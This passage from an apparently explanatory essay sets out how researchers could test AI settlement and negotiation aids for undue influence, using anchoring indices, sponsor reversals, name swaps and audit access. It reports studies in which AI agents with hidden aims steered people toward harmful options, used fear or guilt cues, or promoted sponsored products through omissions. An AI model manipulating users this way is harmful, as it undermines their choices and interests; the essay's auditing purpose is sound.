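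If the influence doesn't shrink, that is just as ambiguous, because users may have good reasons to follow the figure or may be unable to ignore it. Researchers could separate these explanations in a laboratory negotiation by telling some participants that a computer drew their private suggestion at random. A random number contains no information about the claim, so participants have no good reason to follow it, and any influence it still has is anchoring.

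### Asking people whether they stand by the deal

In a second test of concealment, the researcher explains after the agreement how the aid influenced the terms and asks whether the user still accepts them. Salvi and colleagues gave people a real choice between keeping their book and taking $1 instead, then had them choose again after learning which books the chatbot had been promoting.

In the versions where the chatbot actively promoted books, the share of people who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. With the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Only the people who had first kept their book, about 35 percent, could later give it up, because the others had already taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues stress that most of this group still kept their book, but a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

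In a negotiation, this test has a further problem, because people's answers would depend on whether they gained or lost money. A claimant who learns that a high suggestion added $8,000 to the settlement will endorse it, and one who learns that a low suggestion cost $8,000 won't, even if the aid treated both the same way. Asking people about the procedure before they know which suggestion they received would avoid this. They could be asked, for example, "The insurer pays for this tool and chooses its figure. Would you want it to advise you?"

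### Reversing whom the aid serves

To test for a conflict of interest, researchers can give the same file to an aid twice, once with the insurer as its sponsor and once with the claimant. An open advocate should advise the two differently, but an aid that calls itself neutral shouldn't. If it suggests $40,000 for one sponsor and $60,000 for the other, changing the sponsor has moved the advice by $20,000. With an index of 0.4, that would shift the settlement by about $8,000.

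Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a simple version of this measurement with 233 people. Each person talked through invented financial or emotional dilemmas with one of three AI agents. One tried to help, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3 percent of cases with the helpful agent, 61.4 percent with the agent that had only the hidden aim, and 59.6 percent with the agent that also had the tactics. These figures come from the paper's results, but its abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two. In the same dilemmas, 86.8 percent of people found the agent with only the hidden aim helpful.

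The dilemmas were hypothetical, and the researchers had decided in advance which option was best. A negotiation over price has no option that is best for both sides. The near-identical results for the last two agents still matter for testing, because they suggest that a hidden aim can produce most of the effect without any recognisable tactics.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project at Google DeepMind, supports this. It reports nine studies of public policy, investment and health decisions, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one-sided information cards or talk to an AI model with a hidden goal. In some conversations, the model also had instructions to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a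 manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it had those instructions, compared with 8.8 percent when it did not. Yet the model often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally with or without the instructions, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief.

An auditor who searched an aid's messages for pressure and guilt would learn something about how it treats people, but little about how much it changes what they agree to. A bare figure of $40,000 can sway them without any manipulative cue. Omissions matter as well. In the book experiment, the chatbot's caveats about unsponsored books predicted its success better than its praise for sponsored ones, although this is only a correlation. A settlement aid could do something similar by dwelling on the risks of going to court and saying little about the chances of winning.

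Akbulut and colleagues also found that results differed by subject and country. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, and people in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on American injury claims may therefore be a poor guide to how an aid influences separating couples in Australia.

### Swapping names and removing obstacles

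Changing only the name in a case file tests whether an aid's advice depends on traits that shouldn't matter. The salary audits measured only the advice, but the anchoring index can link advice to outcomes. Suppose changing a claimant's name lowers the suggested settlement by $3,000. At an index of 0.4, the actual settlement would fall by $1,200. Detecting that difference directly in settlements would take nearly 1,100 disputes per group, whereas a researcher can send an aid thousands of altered files in an afternoon. This estimate assumes the index is the same for everybody, so it would understate the harm to people who rely on the aid more.

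The remaining warning sign is that a suggestion is hard to refuse. amica lets users accept its suggested split with a button, but if they propose a different one, it asks them to explain it to their former partner. Researchers could waive the explanation for a random half of couples. If those couples' agreements differed more from the suggested split, the effort of explaining had been keeping people closer to it.

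### Simulated bargainers

Language models are a poor substitute for people in measuring anchoring, even though they can play the parties in thousands of negotiations overnight. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested a model whose median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, because it gave the answer it had learned. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. The comparable figure for people is about 0.49. People with an injury claim usually know something about its value but not everything, and this model behaves least like people in that situation.

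The result also depends on how researchers set up the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different instructions, anchors, questions and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 ways to run one anchoring experiment. It showed that these choices can lead to different conclusions. A company could run many versions and publish the one that made its aid look harmless. Registering the design beforehand makes this harder.

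AI is more useful as the participant's counterpart. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose using agents in this role because, unlike people, they can keep the same manner across negotiations. If an agent with a fixed limit plays the insurer every time, settlements should vary less. Halving the standard deviation of settlements cuts the number of human participants needed by three quarters. Vaccaro and Curhan also suggest mapping effects with large numbers of AI negotiations and correcting the results with smaller human samples.

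### Missing limits and disputed thresholds

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know anyone's true reservation value. People who are asked for it may not know it or may give a figure they hope to get. Without it, researchers can't measure precisely how the surplus was divided, but they can still calculate the anchoring index. Random assignment makes the claimants' reservation values similar on average in both groups, so a difference in settlements still reflects the suggestion.

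Someone has to decide how much steering to tolerate, from whom and for what reason, because no formula can set the threshold at which influence becomes undue. An index of 0.4 is close to how far people move towards ordinary advice from another person, and a good lawyer's advice might score higher. An index of 0.1 could still be unacceptable if the aid suggests lower figures to women than to men. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results, so that a company can't pick one that its product happens to pass.

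The legal threshold is even harder to test because the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm, which, as Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers can't ethically cause in an experiment. They can measure small effects when little is at stake, but can only extrapolate from those to whether the same aid would cost someone half of a disability settlement.

### Who could run the tests

| Who | Tests they could run | Data they would need | Main weakness |
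|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Random changes to figures, defaults and disclosures in live disputes | Every suggestion, offer, final term and failed negotiation | It may profit from the steering and can keep the results private |
| Court | Random versions of its own online system, and comparisons with judgments | Case files, settlement terms, defaults and later payments | It may have few cases of each kind and must treat the parties equally |
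| Regulator | The same files with a different name or sponsor | The software, its instructions and objectives, and its logs | Old records rarely contain random variation |
| Outside researcher | Name swaps through the public version, and laboratory bargaining with known limits | Access to the aid, and paid volunteers | Real settlements are out of reach |

The platform has the best data on undue influence, but also the strongest reason not to publish it. Regulators can demand records, but these may not be enough to detect a problem. Allstate's payment data, for example, couldn't show whether an injury had been entered incorrectly. Salvi and colleagues similarly argue that chatbots are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

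A regulator could combine these strengths by requiring a platform to vary its suggestions at random within a narrow range and let an outside researcher analyse the results under a registered plan. The researcher would not need to see the terms of any individual settlement, which would reduce the confidentiality problem. The number of disputes in each group, how many settled, and the average and spread of the settlements would be enough to calculate the index and its margin of error.
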